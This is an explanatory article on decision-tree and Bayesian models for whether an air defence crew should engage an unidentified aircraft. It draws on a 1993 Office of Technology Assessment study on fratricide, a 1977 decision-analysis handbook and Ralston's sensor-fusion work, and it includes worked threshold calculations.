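# Decision-tree models of identification and engagement in air defence

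## The decision an air defence crew faces

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and uncertain events in the order they occur, and every path through it ends in an outcome with a penalty. Analysts apply it to air defence because the crew of a missile battery or a warship faces a short sequence that repeats with every new contact. An unidentified aircraft appears on the radar, the crew judges whether it is friendly or hostile, someone chooses to shoot or to hold, and any missile fired hits or misses. A classification tree is a different model, a series of yes-or-no tests that assigns a label such as "hostile". A crew may use one to judge the aircraft, and the decision tree then covers what the crew does about it.

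The crew can err by destroying a friendly or neutral aircraft or by letting a hostile one through. Military writers call the destruction of one's own or allied forces by friendly fire *fratricide*, and they long put it at about 2 per cent of casualties. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, rejected that figure as unrealistic. Casualty surveys from the Second World War and Vietnam suggested that 15 to 20 per cent might be normal, and in the 1991 Persian Gulf War friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths. The older surveys covered soldiers on the ground, so they don't measure how often air defence crews fire on friendly aircraft.

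### From detection to assessment

Suppose a missile crew's radar detects an aircraft 90 kilometres away, closing at 250 metres per second. (Both figures are invented.) The aircraft would be overhead in six minutes, but the crew has less time than that because it wants to fire before the aircraft can release its weapons.

Detection gives the crew an object's direction and distance. An operator or a computer then joins successive echoes into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and heading. An airborne radar sometimes tracks an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy runway, and few people would then dispute that it is an enemy. But the track can break if the aircraft passes behind a mountain, where the radar may lose it, or flies close to a friendly aircraft, whose echo may merge with its own. The operator who next sees a separate echo no longer knows where that aircraft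 came from.

Identification means giving the track a label. Patriot, the US Army's long-range surface-to-air missile system, has several labels for friends as well as "unknown" and "hostile", and its software can assign them automatically. The crew may still hold fire on a track labelled hostile, because the aircraft may be out of range or a nearer one may be more dangerous. If the crew fires, it assesses the result and may have time for a second shot after a miss.

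Few friendly-fire incidents result from weapon malfunctions. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the 1993 study, modern weapons nearly always go where the crew aims them, and the mistake lies in the choice of target. The first shot is now often fatal, which leaves no chance to correct that mistake. Misidentification is also often the last of several errors. In a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment, misidentified targets accounted for 26 per cent and failures of coordination for 45 per cent. Correct information at any step before the shot could have prevented many of these incidents.

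### Where an identity comes from

The best-known source is IFF (identification, friend or foe). The crew's interrogator sends a pattern of radio pulses toward the radar contact, and a friendly aircraft's transponder sends back a reply, which appears on the radar screen beside the echo. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the study, describes the Mark XII, the American system of 1993. It sent interrogations at 1.03 gigahertz and received replies at 1.09 gigahertz, and in its encrypted mode the transponder replied only to interrogations with a valid code. Encryption guards against an enemy who fakes an interrogation to make friendly aircraft give away their positions, or fakes a reply to fly through the defences as a friend.

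A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend. Silence is much harder to interpret because it has many possible causes besides hostility. The transponder may have failed or been damaged in battle, or an enemy may be jamming the signal. An allied aircraft may carry no compatible equipment; few American allies used the Mark XII in 1993. An airliner has only a civil transponder, which answers air traffic control on the same frequencies but without the military encryption. Pilots also switch the equipment off; several told the agency's analysts that over Vietnam they had done so as soon as they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a query, even a friendly one, would trigger a reply and reveal them.

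An aircraft that does not reply to IFF is classed as "unknown", because the system can confirm a friend but has no response that means "enemy". How suspicious the crew should be of that aircraft depends partly on who else is flying. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* points out that where one side has overwhelming air superiority, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly. A missing reply would then be a poor reason to fire.

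Visual identification needs no equipment on the other aircraft, but many missiles reach well beyond the range of the human eye. Even at close range, people confuse similar shapes. During the Battle of Britain, Canadian pilots in Hurricane fighters mistook three British Blenheims for German Junkers Ju 88s. The first section broke off when its leader saw the error. The second attacked, partly because its pilots mistook the Blenheims' recognition flares for tracer fire, and all three Blenheims were lost. Later aircraft can also look alike. The Soviet-designed Su-27 resembles the American F-14 when seen from ahead or behind.

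Non-cooperative target recognition works at longer range and identifies an aircraft type from its radar or other signature, without any reply from the aircraft. In one version, radar waves enter the air intake, strike the spinning blades and return with small frequency shifts characteristic of that engine. This requires a suitable viewing angle and identifies only the engine, which different aircraft can share, as the Boeing 757 airliner and the C-17 military transport do. High-resolution radar, still in development in 1993, uses pulses a few billionths of a second long to pick out separate reflecting surfaces on the airframe, which a computer compares with a catalogue. The catalogue has to cover every potentially hostile aircraft from every angle, and an enemy who learned which features mattered could try to alter them. A third technique is to listen for an aircraft's own radio and radar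 transmissions, which helps only when it transmits.

Unlike IFF, these methods can provide positive evidence that an aircraft is hostile, although on test ranges a few per cent of the aircraft they marked as hostile were friendly. They also depend on the two sides flying different types of aircraft. This was largely true of NATO and the Warsaw Pact during the Cold War, but in the 1991 Gulf War Iraq flew some of the same French-built types as France, which was fighting against it.

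Under airspace procedures, crews identify an aircraft by its behaviour. The U.S. Army field manual *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022) lists geography, altitude, heading, time and manoeuvre as the means of separating airspace users. Friendly pilots might, for example, return through an agreed corridor at an agreed height. A friendly aircraft that strays from this route because it is lost or damaged then looks hostile. An enemy can find the corridor by watching traffic and then use it, so commanders have to move corridors frequently, which makes mistakes by their own pilots more likely. Crews also give an aircraft the same label as its neighbours, a practice informally called "guilt by association". This usually works, but crews may label a friendly fighter as hostile when it is chasing an enemy.

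Data links bring in identifications made by others, such as the crew of a radar aircraft with a better view. Patriot batteries in 1993 could not positively identify an enemy aircraft on their own and relied on higher headquarters to do it. In a large battle, messages could saturate the network and delay the identification. The receiving crew also inherits the sender's mistakes and often has no way to check for them.

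### Rules for aircraft that stay unknown

Since every source leaves some aircraft unidentified, commanders decide in advance how crews should treat them and set this out in rules of engagement, the orders that state when a force may fire. In air defence these rules cover the criteria for identification, the rank of commander who may authorise a shot and the right of self-defence, which applies at all times. They also include a weapon control status, a standing order for a particular area and period. The U.S. Army uses three such statuses.

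| Status | Aircraft identified as friendly | Unknown aircraft | Aircraft identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | Do not fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | Do not fire | Do not fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | Do not fire | Do not fire | Fire only on a higher order |

*Self-defence is an exception throughout, and under weapons hold a higher authority can order fire on any target.*

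Each status in effect sets a default for aircraft that the crew has not conclusively identified. On the same evidence, the crew may fire on a silent track under weapons free but not under weapons tight, which is the normal status. Weapons hold has the same default as weapons tight for an unknown aircraft, but the two differ for an aircraft that the crew has already identified as hostile.

"Hold", "hold fire" and "cease fire" are easy to confuse. In a decision tree, "hold" is the choice not to fire now, which a crew can make under any status. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if the equipment allows, to prevent missiles already in flight from reaching the target. "Cease fire" also stops further shots at a target but lets missiles in flight continue.

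Who makes the decision also varies. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement. Under decentralised control, the unit decides within the rules while headquarters monitors it and intervenes only when necessary. A unit that has lost all communications operates autonomously under the last rules it received, without any identification that would have come over a data link.

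Commanders choose different defaults for unknown aircraft because the harm an enemy can do by getting through depends on what they are defending. *Avoiding Fratricide* compares the defence of an aircraft carrier with that of a wide area. Shooting down a friend was equally bad in both, but a single attacker that reaches a carrier may disable it for a long period. In wartime the US Navy therefore required approaching aircraft to prove that they were friendly or at least harmless. Over a large area with several layers of defence, an intruder that gets past one layer meets the next, and the assets below are more dispersed. The defenders there assumed that an unknown aircraft might be friendly until they had positive evidence against it.

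That difference affects which sensor is worth buying. Carrier crews begin by suspecting everyone, so they gain most from a reliable way to recognise friends, such as IFF. Area defenders already hold fire on unknowns, so a friend's reply changes little for them, and they need a sensor that can recognise an enemy.

### Fighters and missiles in the same airspace, as of 1993

Commanders also trade off the two errors when they divide up airspace. In 1993 the agency's analysts singled out the use of fighters and surface-to-air missiles in the same area as a case where the danger of fratricide was the main constraint on tactics. The usual solution was to separate them. Friendly aircraft stayed out of missile engagement zones except in undefended corridors, so missile crews could treat any aircraft elsewhere in the zone as hostile. In fighter engagement zones, missile crews did not routinely fire.

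Patriot's range was so great that in Europe fighters and missiles could both reach almost the whole area. Keeping them apart meant giving up much of the capability that justified the missile's price, so the Army and Air Force began testing joint engagement zones, in which both would operate. Individual batteries in these zones had to receive reliable identifications in time to use them.

Commanders took the cautious course in the Gulf War and kept Patriot on weapons hold against aircraft throughout. Friendly aircraft violated the Army's air defence areas many times, but no ground-based unit shot one down. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* adds that, as a result, Patriot played essentially no role against aircraft. The coalition could accept this because it controlled the air, but a force under heavy air attack might not be able to. Some critics alleged that strict identification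 rules had done harm even in the Gulf War, by sparing an Iraqi fighter that later shot down a US Navy jet. The Defense Department was uncertain but believed that a surface-to-air missile had destroyed the jet.

The Office of Technology Assessment drew total losses as a U-shaped curve against the strictness of precautions. As precautions become stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere between no precautions and the strictest ones. The curve is a sketch without measured values, so a commander cannot use it to find where the minimum lies.

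### The choice as a decision tree

A decision tree makes the same trade-off explicit for a single aircraft. It branches at decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, where a person chooses what to do, and at chance nodes, usually drawn as circles, where the outcome is outside that person's control.

The basic tree starts at a square with two branches, shoot and hold. The shoot branch leads to a circle that divides into enemy, with probability *p*, and friend, with probability 1 − *p*. Each of those branches leads to another circle, where the missile hits with probability *k* or misses with probability 1 − *k*. The tree counts every hit as a kill, so *k* is the kill probability, the chance that one shot destroys its target. The hold branch leads to a single circle that divides into enemy and friend with the same probabilities, because the crew's choice does not change what the aircraft is.

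A decision tree follows the order in which the decision-maker learns things, so the friend-or-enemy circle comes after the decision, even though the aircraft was one or the other long before the radar detected it. If the friend-or-enemy fork came first, with a separate shoot-or-hold choice on each branch, the tree would describe a crew that knew the answer before it chose, and such a crew would have no reason to fire on a friend. The real crew must make a single choice without knowing which kind of aircraft it faces. Everything it has learned from IFF, radar signatures, corridors and data links enters the tree through the value of *p*.

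The last inputs to the tree are three losses: *C_F* for destroying a friend, *C_H* for letting a hostile through, and *m* for firing a missile. The tree has six outcomes.

| Choice | Aircraft | Shot | Outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | Friend | Hit | Friend destroyed | *C_F* + *m* |
| Shoot | Friend | Miss | Friend survives, missile spent | *m* |
| Shoot | Enemy | Hit | Hostile destroyed | *m* |
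| Shoot | Enemy | Miss | Hostile let through, missile spent | *C_H* + *m* |
| Hold | Friend | None | Friend passes safely | 0 |
| Hold | Enemy | None | Hostile let through | *C_H* |

The table makes several simplifications. "Friend" includes neutral aircraft and airliners, although an analyst could give them a separate branch with its own loss value. The tree allows only one decision, so holding fire counts as letting a hostile through, but a crew with time to look again could still fire later. *C_H* is an average over what the hostile might do next, so it is large near a carrier and smaller where there is another layer of defence behind the first.

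The costs need a common scale, and *C_F* is especially hard to place on one. It includes the loss of the aircraft and the people aboard, but also the effect on the troops who remain. The Army's Center for Army Lessons Learned found that units involved in fratricide lost confidence in their leaders, hesitated to use supporting weapons and became less aggressive. An analyst who counts only the aircraft will set *C_F* too low, and therefore also the engagement threshold, which is the probability of "hostile" above which shooting has the lower expected cost.

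## Solving the basic tree: when to shoot and when to hold

An analyst solves the tree by folding back, which means starting from the outcomes and working back to the first decision. At a chance node, the analyst multiplies the loss on each branch by its probability and adds the results. This sum, the expected loss, replaces the node. At a decision node, the analyst keeps the branch with the lowest expected loss and discards the rest. The basic tree has only one decision node, at the start, so nearly all the calculation is averaging at chance nodes.

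### The expected cost of each choice

Holding costs something only if the aircraft is an enemy, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_H*.

For shooting, the analyst begins with the two hit-or-miss nodes at the far end. The outcomes average (1 − *k*)*C_H* + *m* against an enemy and *k* × *C_F* + *m* against a friend. Weighting these two averages by *p* and 1 − *p* gives the expected cost of shooting:

*p*(1 − *k*)*C_H* + (1 − *p*)*k* × *C_F* + *m*

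Suppose destroying a friend is nine times as bad as letting a hostile through, so *C_F* = 9 and *C_H* = 1. The kill probability is 0.7 and missiles cost nothing. (These values are invented, as are all others in this section except those from a 1977 handbook and a 2006 study.) If the aircraft is hostile with probability 0.8, the expected loss is 0.80 from holding and 0.24 + 1.26 = 1.50 from shooting, so the crew should hold. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss is 0.95 from holding and 0.285 + 0.315 = 0.60 from shooting, so the crew should shoot.

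Holding fire can be the better choice even when an aircraft is probably hostile. If 80 of 100 aircraft are hostile and 20 are friendly, a crew that fires once at each will on average destroy 56 hostiles and 14 friends, and let 24 hostiles through. With a loss of 9 for each friend destroyed and 1 for each hostile that gets through, the total loss is 14 × 9 + 24 = 150. A crew that always holds fire lets all 80 hostiles through, for a total loss of 80.

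An expected cost is an average, so it may not equal the cost of any possible outcome. In this example, a single engagement costs 0, 1 or 9, never 1.50. Minimising the average suits a force that faces many such choices and can absorb any one loss. Barclay, Brown and Kelly (1977) call this attitude risk-neutral in *Handbook for Decision Analysis*, and warn that it can mislead when a single loss would be very large for the person deciding. Most individuals, for example, would refuse an even chance of winning or losing a million dollars. In such cases, analysts replace each cost with a utility, a number that also reflects the decision-maker's attitude to risk, and fold the tree back as before.

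### The engagement threshold

Shooting has the lower expected cost when the damage that the shot should prevent exceeds the damage that it should do, including the price of the missile. Subtracting *p*(1 − *k*)*C_H* from the cost of each choice turns the comparison into

*p* × *k* × *C_H* > (1 − *p*)*k* × *C_F* + *m*

Dividing by *k* and solving for *p* gives the engagement threshold, written *p*\*:

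*p*\* = (*C_F* + *m*/*k*) / (*C_F* + *C_H*)

The threshold in the example is 0.90 when missiles are free. If a missile costs 0.07, *m*/*k* is 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.91.

When missiles are free, the kill probability disappears from the formula because a miss has the same result as holding fire. Halving the kill probability halves both the chance of stopping an enemy and the chance of killing a friend, so the balance between them stays the same. The kill probability does change how much better one choice is than the other. At *p* = 0.95, shooting is better than holding by 0.35 if the kill probability is 0.7, and by 0.50 if the missile never misses.

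When the model includes the cost of missiles, firing a less accurate weapon requires more certainty that the target is an enemy. The average missile cost per hit is *m*/*k*, which rises as accuracy falls. With a kill probability of 0.1 and a missile cost of 0.07, the threshold is 0.97. If the kill probability is below 0.07, the threshold exceeds 1, and the shot isn't worth the missile's cost even when the target is certainly an enemy.

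The kill probability also matters if friends and enemies are not equally easy to hit. An enemy pilot may be jamming the radar or manoeuvring hard, while a friend who does not expect an attack may fly straight on. Let the kill probability be 0.7 against a hostile and 0.9 against a friend. With free missiles, the threshold becomes

(0.9 × 9) / (0.9 × 9 + 0.7 × 1) = 8.1/8.8

or about 0.92. If friends were the harder target, at 0.5, it would fall to about 0.87.

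The threshold depends more on how much worse it is to destroy a friend than to let a hostile through. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.80, and if it is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 0.95. A crew that is 90 per cent sure a target is hostile would shoot in the first case and hold in the second.

### What perfect identification is worth

The tree also gives the value of better information. If a sensor always told the crew correctly, before it had to choose, whether the aircraft was a friend, the friend-or-enemy node would move in front of the decision. The crew would shoot at every enemy and at no friends. With free missiles, its only remaining cost would come from misses, with an expected value of *p*(1 − *k*)*C_H*. The value of perfect identification is the expected cost of the better choice without the sensor minus this amount.

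| Probability of hostile | Hold | Shoot | With perfect identification | Value of perfect identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.30 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.50 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.285 | 0.315 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.297 | 0.063 |

*Invented values: C_F = 9, C_H = 1, k = 0.7, m = 0. One unit is the cost of letting one hostile through.*

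Perfect identification is most valuable at the threshold, where the crew has no reason to prefer shooting or holding. It helps below the threshold by revealing enemies that the crew would have let pass, and above it by revealing friends that the crew would have shot.

These figures are upper limits, because no real sensor can be worth more than a perfect one. A sensor can also be worth nothing if its readings can't change the crew's decision. For example, if a crew starts at a probability of 0.3 and no reading could raise it above 0.6, the crew will hold regardless of what the sensor shows.

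The upper limit can be much too high for a sensor that measures something other than identity. In Barclay and colleagues' example of preparing for an evacuation from Cyprus, knowing the true situation in advance would save an expected $2.16 million. A perfect report on the level of activity there, which is only a clue to whether an evacuation will be necessary, would save $0.28 million according to the handbook's table. IFF has the same limitation, since a missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile.

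### Airliners as a third branch

An airliner may carry hundreds of people and a fighter only one or two, so an analyst may divide the friend-or-enemy node into three branches and give civil aircraft their own cost, *C_C*. If all three are equally easy to hit and missiles are free, the crew should shoot only when

P(hostile) × *C_H* > P(friend) × *C_F* + P(civil) × *C_C*

In the earlier case, the aircraft was hostile with probability 0.95 and the crew should shoot. Suppose now that the remaining 0.05 consists of 0.04 for a military friend and 0.01 for an airliner, and that destroying the airliner carries a loss of 100. The expected loss from holding fire is still 0.95. The expected loss from shooting is about 1.24, made up of 0.285 for hostiles that survive, 0.252 for friends and 0.70 for airliners. The crew should now hold, although the aircraft is as likely to be hostile as before.

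An even smaller chance that the aircraft is an airliner is enough to reverse the choice. With the probability that it is hostile fixed at 0.95, shooting and holding are equally good when the chance of an airliner is about 0.0055, or one in 180, which a crew could easily dismiss.

With three branches, the threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile depends on what else it might be. The threshold is about 0.965 when the remaining probability is split four to one between friends and airliners, as here, and 0.99 when the only alternative to an enemy is an airliner. A threshold set for a battlefield with no civil traffic is therefore too low under an air route. Perfect identification is also worth more under an air route. When the probability that the aircraft is an enemy is 0.95, the value of perfect identification rises from 0.315 without civil traffic to 0.665 with it.

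### A fictional naval case from 1977

The last chapter of the handbook applies a decision tree to an unidentified aircraft. The captain of a fictional ship, the USS *Herringbone*, had permission to fire at will but held his fire. The aircraft turned out to be an enemy and bombed the ship. The captain's task force commander asks a consultant whether holding fire was a mistake.

The commander puts the probability that the aircraft is an enemy at 0.15 and the kill probability at 0.7. He thinks an enemy aircraft that gets through has a 35 per cent chance of hitting the ship, or 20 per cent if the crew has fired at it and spoiled its bombing run. He then values each outcome in millions of "equivalent dollars", counting lives, equipment, politics and morale.

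| Choice | Aircraft | Result | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | Friend | Friend killed | −10.0 |
| Shoot | Friend | Shot misses | −3.3 |
| Shoot | Enemy | Enemy killed | +5.8 |
| Shoot | Enemy | Shot misses, bomb hits ship | −26.9 |
| Shoot | Enemy | Shot misses, bomb misses | −1.2 |
| Hold | Friend | Nothing happens | 0 |
| Hold | Enemy | Bomb hits ship | −28.8 |
| Hold | Enemy | Bomb misses | −2.5 |

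These numbers are values, so the better choice is the one with the higher expected value. Folding back the tree gives −1.8 for holding and −6.5 for shooting. If the captain shared these estimates, he was right to hold, even though the outcome was bad. The threshold for shooting is 37 per cent, far below the 90 per cent of the earlier example, because a bombed ship is worse for the commander than a lost friendly aircraft.

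The consultant next varies the kill probability from 0.5 to 1, and the threshold stays within about one percentage point of 37 per cent. This is a little surprising. The kill probability would drop out of the calculation if a miss had no consequences, but in the handbook's tree a miss causes political trouble if the aircraft is a friend and spoils the bomber's aim if it is an enemy. The threshold hardly moves because the ratio of loss to gain is similar for hits and misses. Compared with holding, a hit loses 10.0 against a friend and gains 17.5 against an enemy, a ratio of 0.57. A miss loses 3.3 and gains about 5.4, a ratio of 0.62. If the ratios had differed more, the commander would have needed a better estimate of his weapon's accuracy.

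When the consultant also cuts the weight of politics to a quarter, the threshold falls only from 37 to 34 per cent. Barclay and colleagues explain that the outcomes fall in roughly the same order on every scale, so changing the weight of one scale has little effect on the choice. But cutting the weight changes the penalties for both errors together. If only the penalty for killing a friend doubles, from 10 to 20, the threshold rises to about 52 per cent.

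### Who sets the costs, and whether anyone should

The commander's cost figures rely heavily on judgement. He values an American pilot at $1 million, the price of training a replacement, and an enemy pilot at $3 million, because the enemy has so few. He values a ship's officer at half as much as an American pilot and an enlisted man at a fifth. Political damage outweighs all of these, making up $17 million of the $28.8 million lost when an enemy bombs a ship that has not fired, while the 25 men killed account for $5.9 million. He considers that outcome three times as bad politically as shooting down an American aircraft. A commander who expects blame for holding fire will therefore have a lower threshold for firing than one who considers only the deaths.

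A crew with a few minutes to act cannot work through such questions, so someone has to settle them beforehand. In the handbook's scheme, the task force's planning staff enters the values, following orders from the commander or higher command. A fleet commander might order a 20 per cent cut in aircraft losses, which would change the weight given to equipment. There is a case for dividing the job between the local commander and a higher authority. The harm done by a hostile that gets through depends on what the unit is defending, which the local commander knows best. Shooting down an airliner harms the whole country and its relations with other states, so the value assigned to that outcome should not vary from one battery to the next.

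The fictional commander complains that numbers lend "spurious precision" to judgements he feels vague about. The consultant suggests varying the doubtful numbers to see whether the choice changes. Phillips, a co-author of the 1977 handbook, argues in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* that people can agree on what to do without agreeing on the inputs. He describes a British manufacturer whose board had refused for 11 months to redesign an unsafe product. Board members disputed several figures in the decision tree, but the tree would have favoured the old design only if three figures were changed together. None of them believed all three changes, so they approved the new design. Two air defence commanders could agree in the same way. If one uses a cost ratio of 4 and the other a ratio of 19, both hold below a probability of 0.80 and both shoot above 0.95. They disagree only between those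 values, where many difficult cases may lie.

An analyst can also state the conditions under which each choice is better and leave the valuation to others. Von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan (2006), in *Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?*, used a decision tree to assess devices that deflect shoulder-fired missiles. They concluded that the devices could be cost-effective if the chance of an attack within ten years exceeded about 40 per cent, the economic losses exceeded about $75 billion and the equipment cost less than about $15 billion. Some hotly disputed inputs, such as the chance that an airliner would survive a hit, barely affected the result.

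Even if the arithmetic is robust, some would object that lives cannot be given a numerical value, and that it is wrong to trade a friendly pilot or a planeload of passengers against military damage as if they were goods. The handbook is particularly open to this objection because it counts an enlisted man as a fifth of a pilot and an enemy's death as a gain.

Defenders of the method can reply that a force which fires at all has already accepted some such trade. No sensor gives certainty, so a crew that would never risk killing a friend could never shoot. With free missiles, the threshold formula also works in reverse:

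*C_F* / *C_H* = *p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)

An order to fire only when the probability that a target is hostile exceeds 0.90 implies that shooting down one friend is as bad as letting nine hostiles through. At a threshold of 0.99, the ratio is 99 to one. A rule that states no probability still implies a range. If crews following it hold fire at 0.80 and shoot at 0.95, the ratio is between 4 and 19. The two losses don't need to be measured in dollars, because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

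This reply rebuts the claim that a firing rule can avoid trade-offs, but it does not prove that the people who wrote the rule weighed one kind of loss against another. They may have forbidden attacks on civil aircraft as a matter of duty, whatever an enemy might do as a result. In that case, the ratio inferred from the rule would describe its effects, not their reasons. They could still use the tree without assigning values to the outcomes. In the example of a hundred aircraft, always firing would be expected to destroy 56 hostiles and 14 friends, and they could judge those numbers directly.

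### Where the method came from

*Decision Analysis in Management Science*, a review of the field's research in that journal, traces the ideas behind decision analysis at least to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738 and Thomas Bayes in 1763. Mathematicians were studying military identification before decision trees became common. Bellman, Blackwell and Lasalle (1949), in *Application of Theory of Games to Identification of Friend and Foe*, studied a player who must choose between two courses of action. Their memorandum for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used game theory, which treats the enemy as an opponent with his own strategy. A decision tree includes the enemy only through probabilities, so it does not by itself show how he would respond to a known firing rule.

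Decision trees became a standard tool through business teaching. Raiffa (2002), in *Decision Analysis*, recalls that he began as an operations researcher on submarine detection in the late 1940s and then taught statistics at Columbia University. His colleagues there accepted probabilities only as long-run frequencies, not as judgements. On their view, most of the chance nodes in a tree could not be given probabilities, so Raiffa had little use for trees. The same restriction would make the air defence tree impossible to solve in a case like the *Herringbone*'s, where no enemy had attacked from the air before and the commander's 15 per cent was a judgement.

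Raiffa moved to Harvard after a job offer in 1957 and began working with Robert Schlaifer, a classicist whom the Business School had assigned to teach statistics. Schlaifer had decided on his own that managers should supply probabilities from their judgement. Many of their students were bright but knew little mathematics, so Raiffa drew their problems as trees with four steps: choose an experiment, see the result, choose an action and learn the truth. An air defence crew follows the same sequence when it interrogates an aircraft, sees a reply or silence, shoots or holds, and finds out what the aircraft was. Raiffa and his colleagues also collected estimates from working engineers and marketing specialists, and found them overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time contained it only about a third of the time.

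Raiffa started teaching a course called decision analysis in 1964. Ronald Howard of Stanford University chose the same name independently, and Raiffa credits him with the first published paper to use it, in 1966. Raiffa published his textbook in 1968. American defence agencies took up the method in the 1970s. Decisions and Designs, the firm that wrote the 1977 handbook, also worked on computer displays to help naval task force commanders make decisions in crises and combat.

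The fictional commander in the handbook points out that his captain would never have had time for such an analysis. The consultant proposes building the tree in advance and storing it in the ship's tactical computer. Staff would occasionally update the costs and kill probabilities, while the computer would recalculate the probability that a contact is an enemy with each new sensor report. The screen would show that probability beside the threshold at which the commander should free weapons.

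## From sensor readings to a probability that the aircraft is hostile

Bayes' rule determines how much each IFF query, sighting or message should change the probability that an aircraft is hostile. The calculation starts from the prior, which is the probability before the crew considers this evidence, and ends with the posterior, the probability afterwards.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 aircraft in an area are hostile and 900 are friendly. If 90 per cent of hostiles and 40 per cent of friends fail to answer an IFF query, the crew will meet 90 silent hostiles and 360 silent friends. The probability that a silent aircraft is hostile is therefore 90/450, or 0.20, up from 0.10 before the query.

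The same calculation is quicker in odds, which are the probability of "hostile" divided by the probability of "friend". A probability of 0.1 is the same as odds of 1/9, and odds of *o* convert back to a probability of *o*/(1 + *o*). In this form, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the reading if the aircraft is hostile divided by its probability if the aircraft is friendly. For a missing reply, it is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the aircraft is hostile, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

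In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) used this rule to build a complete identification method for the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation. He describes each source by a performance matrix, which gives the probability of each possible reading if the aircraft is friendly and if it is hostile. The values in his example are arbitrary and do not describe any real system.

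| Source | Reading | From a friend | From a hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| IFF | No reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Visual | Friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Visual | Hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Visual | Cannot identify | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Radar signature | Friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Radar signature | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
| Radar signature | Cannot identify | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
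| Data link | Friend | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Data link | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Data link | No identification | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

*Hypothetical values from Ralston; the last column is the fourth divided by the third.*

A failure to identify the aircraft can still be evidence. When the data link returns no identification, the ratio is 3, because the network recognises 70 per cent of friends and an aircraft it doesn't recognise is therefore less likely to be one. An observer's failure to make out the aircraft is not evidence, because it happens equally often with friends and hostiles.

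With a prior of 0.1 again, the missing IFF reply raises the probability to 0.20. If an observer then reports a hostile type, the odds rise by a factor of 5, from 0.25 to 1.25, and the probability becomes 0.56. If signature recognition also indicates a hostile type, the odds rise by a factor of 6, from 1.25 to 7.5, and the probability becomes 0.88. The order of the readings does not affect the result.

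All three readings suggest that the aircraft is hostile, and their likelihood ratios multiply to 67.5, which is strong evidence. But before the readings, the crew expected nine friendly aircraft for every hostile one, so the probability that this one is hostile rises only to about 0.88. A crew using the earlier engagement threshold of 0.90 would still not engage.

### Ranking the 54 joint readings

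IFF has two readings and each of the other three sources has three, so the four sources can produce 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 joint readings. If the sources are independent, the likelihood ratio of a joint reading is the product of the four individual ratios. The highest ratio is 270, for an aircraft that does not reply to IFF and that every other source reports as hostile. The lowest is 1/1,680, for an aircraft that all four sources report as friendly.

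A complete identification rule specifies, for each of the 54 joint readings, whether to declare an aircraft hostile. There are 2^54 such rules, or more than 10^16, far too many to test one by one. Ralston instead ranks the readings by likelihood ratio. He starts with the rule "never declare hostile" and adds one reading at a time, beginning with the highest ratio, until the rule declares every aircraft hostile. Each step adds the remaining reading that correctly identifies the most hostiles for each friend it misidentifies.

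This produces 55 rules, counting the two extremes. No other rule based on the same sensors can catch more hostiles without also misnaming more friends. Plotted on a graph, the 55 rules form the identification system operating characteristic, a name Ralston adapts from the curve that radar engineers use to compare detections with false alarms. Some points on it are:

| Readings that count as hostile | Lowest ratio included | Hostiles caught | Friends misnamed |
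|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
| Top 1 | 270 | 2.7% | 0.01% |
| Top 2 | 202.5 | 12.8% | 0.06% |
| Top 6 | 36.8 | 48.7% | 0.96% |
| Top 11 | 9.8 | 55.9% | 1.6% |
| Top 14 | 7.4 | 77.5% | 4.5% |
| All 54 | 0.0006 | 100% | 100% |

*Calculated from Ralston's hypothetical values.*

Only 2.7 per cent of hostile aircraft produce the top joint reading on the list, in which all sources indicate hostile, because each source often fails to identify an enemy. A commander who required complete agreement would therefore let 97 per cent of attackers through. Treating any of the top six readings as hostile catches nearly half of the attackers, but raises the share of friends misidentified as hostile to almost 1 per cent.

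The curve depends only on the sensors, so two commanders with the same equipment have the same curve. The best operating point on it depends on how many friendly aircraft are flying and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Five labels and a threshold of 81

Ralston's example uses five labels from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's shipborne air defence system. They are "hostile", "unknown, assume enemy", "unknown, evaluated", "unknown, assume friend" and "friend". Generally, only "hostile" leads directly to an engagement. He assigns a penalty to each combination of label and true identity. The penalty is highest for labelling a friend "hostile" and zero for a correct "friend" or "hostile".

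The boundary between "hostile" and "assume enemy" follows from weighing the two errors. Let *A* be the extra cost of using the stronger label if the aircraft is a friend, and *B* the cost that it saves if the aircraft is an enemy. "Hostile" is then the cheaper label for a given joint reading when

P(hostile) × P(reading | hostile) × *B* > P(friend) × P(reading | friend) × *A*

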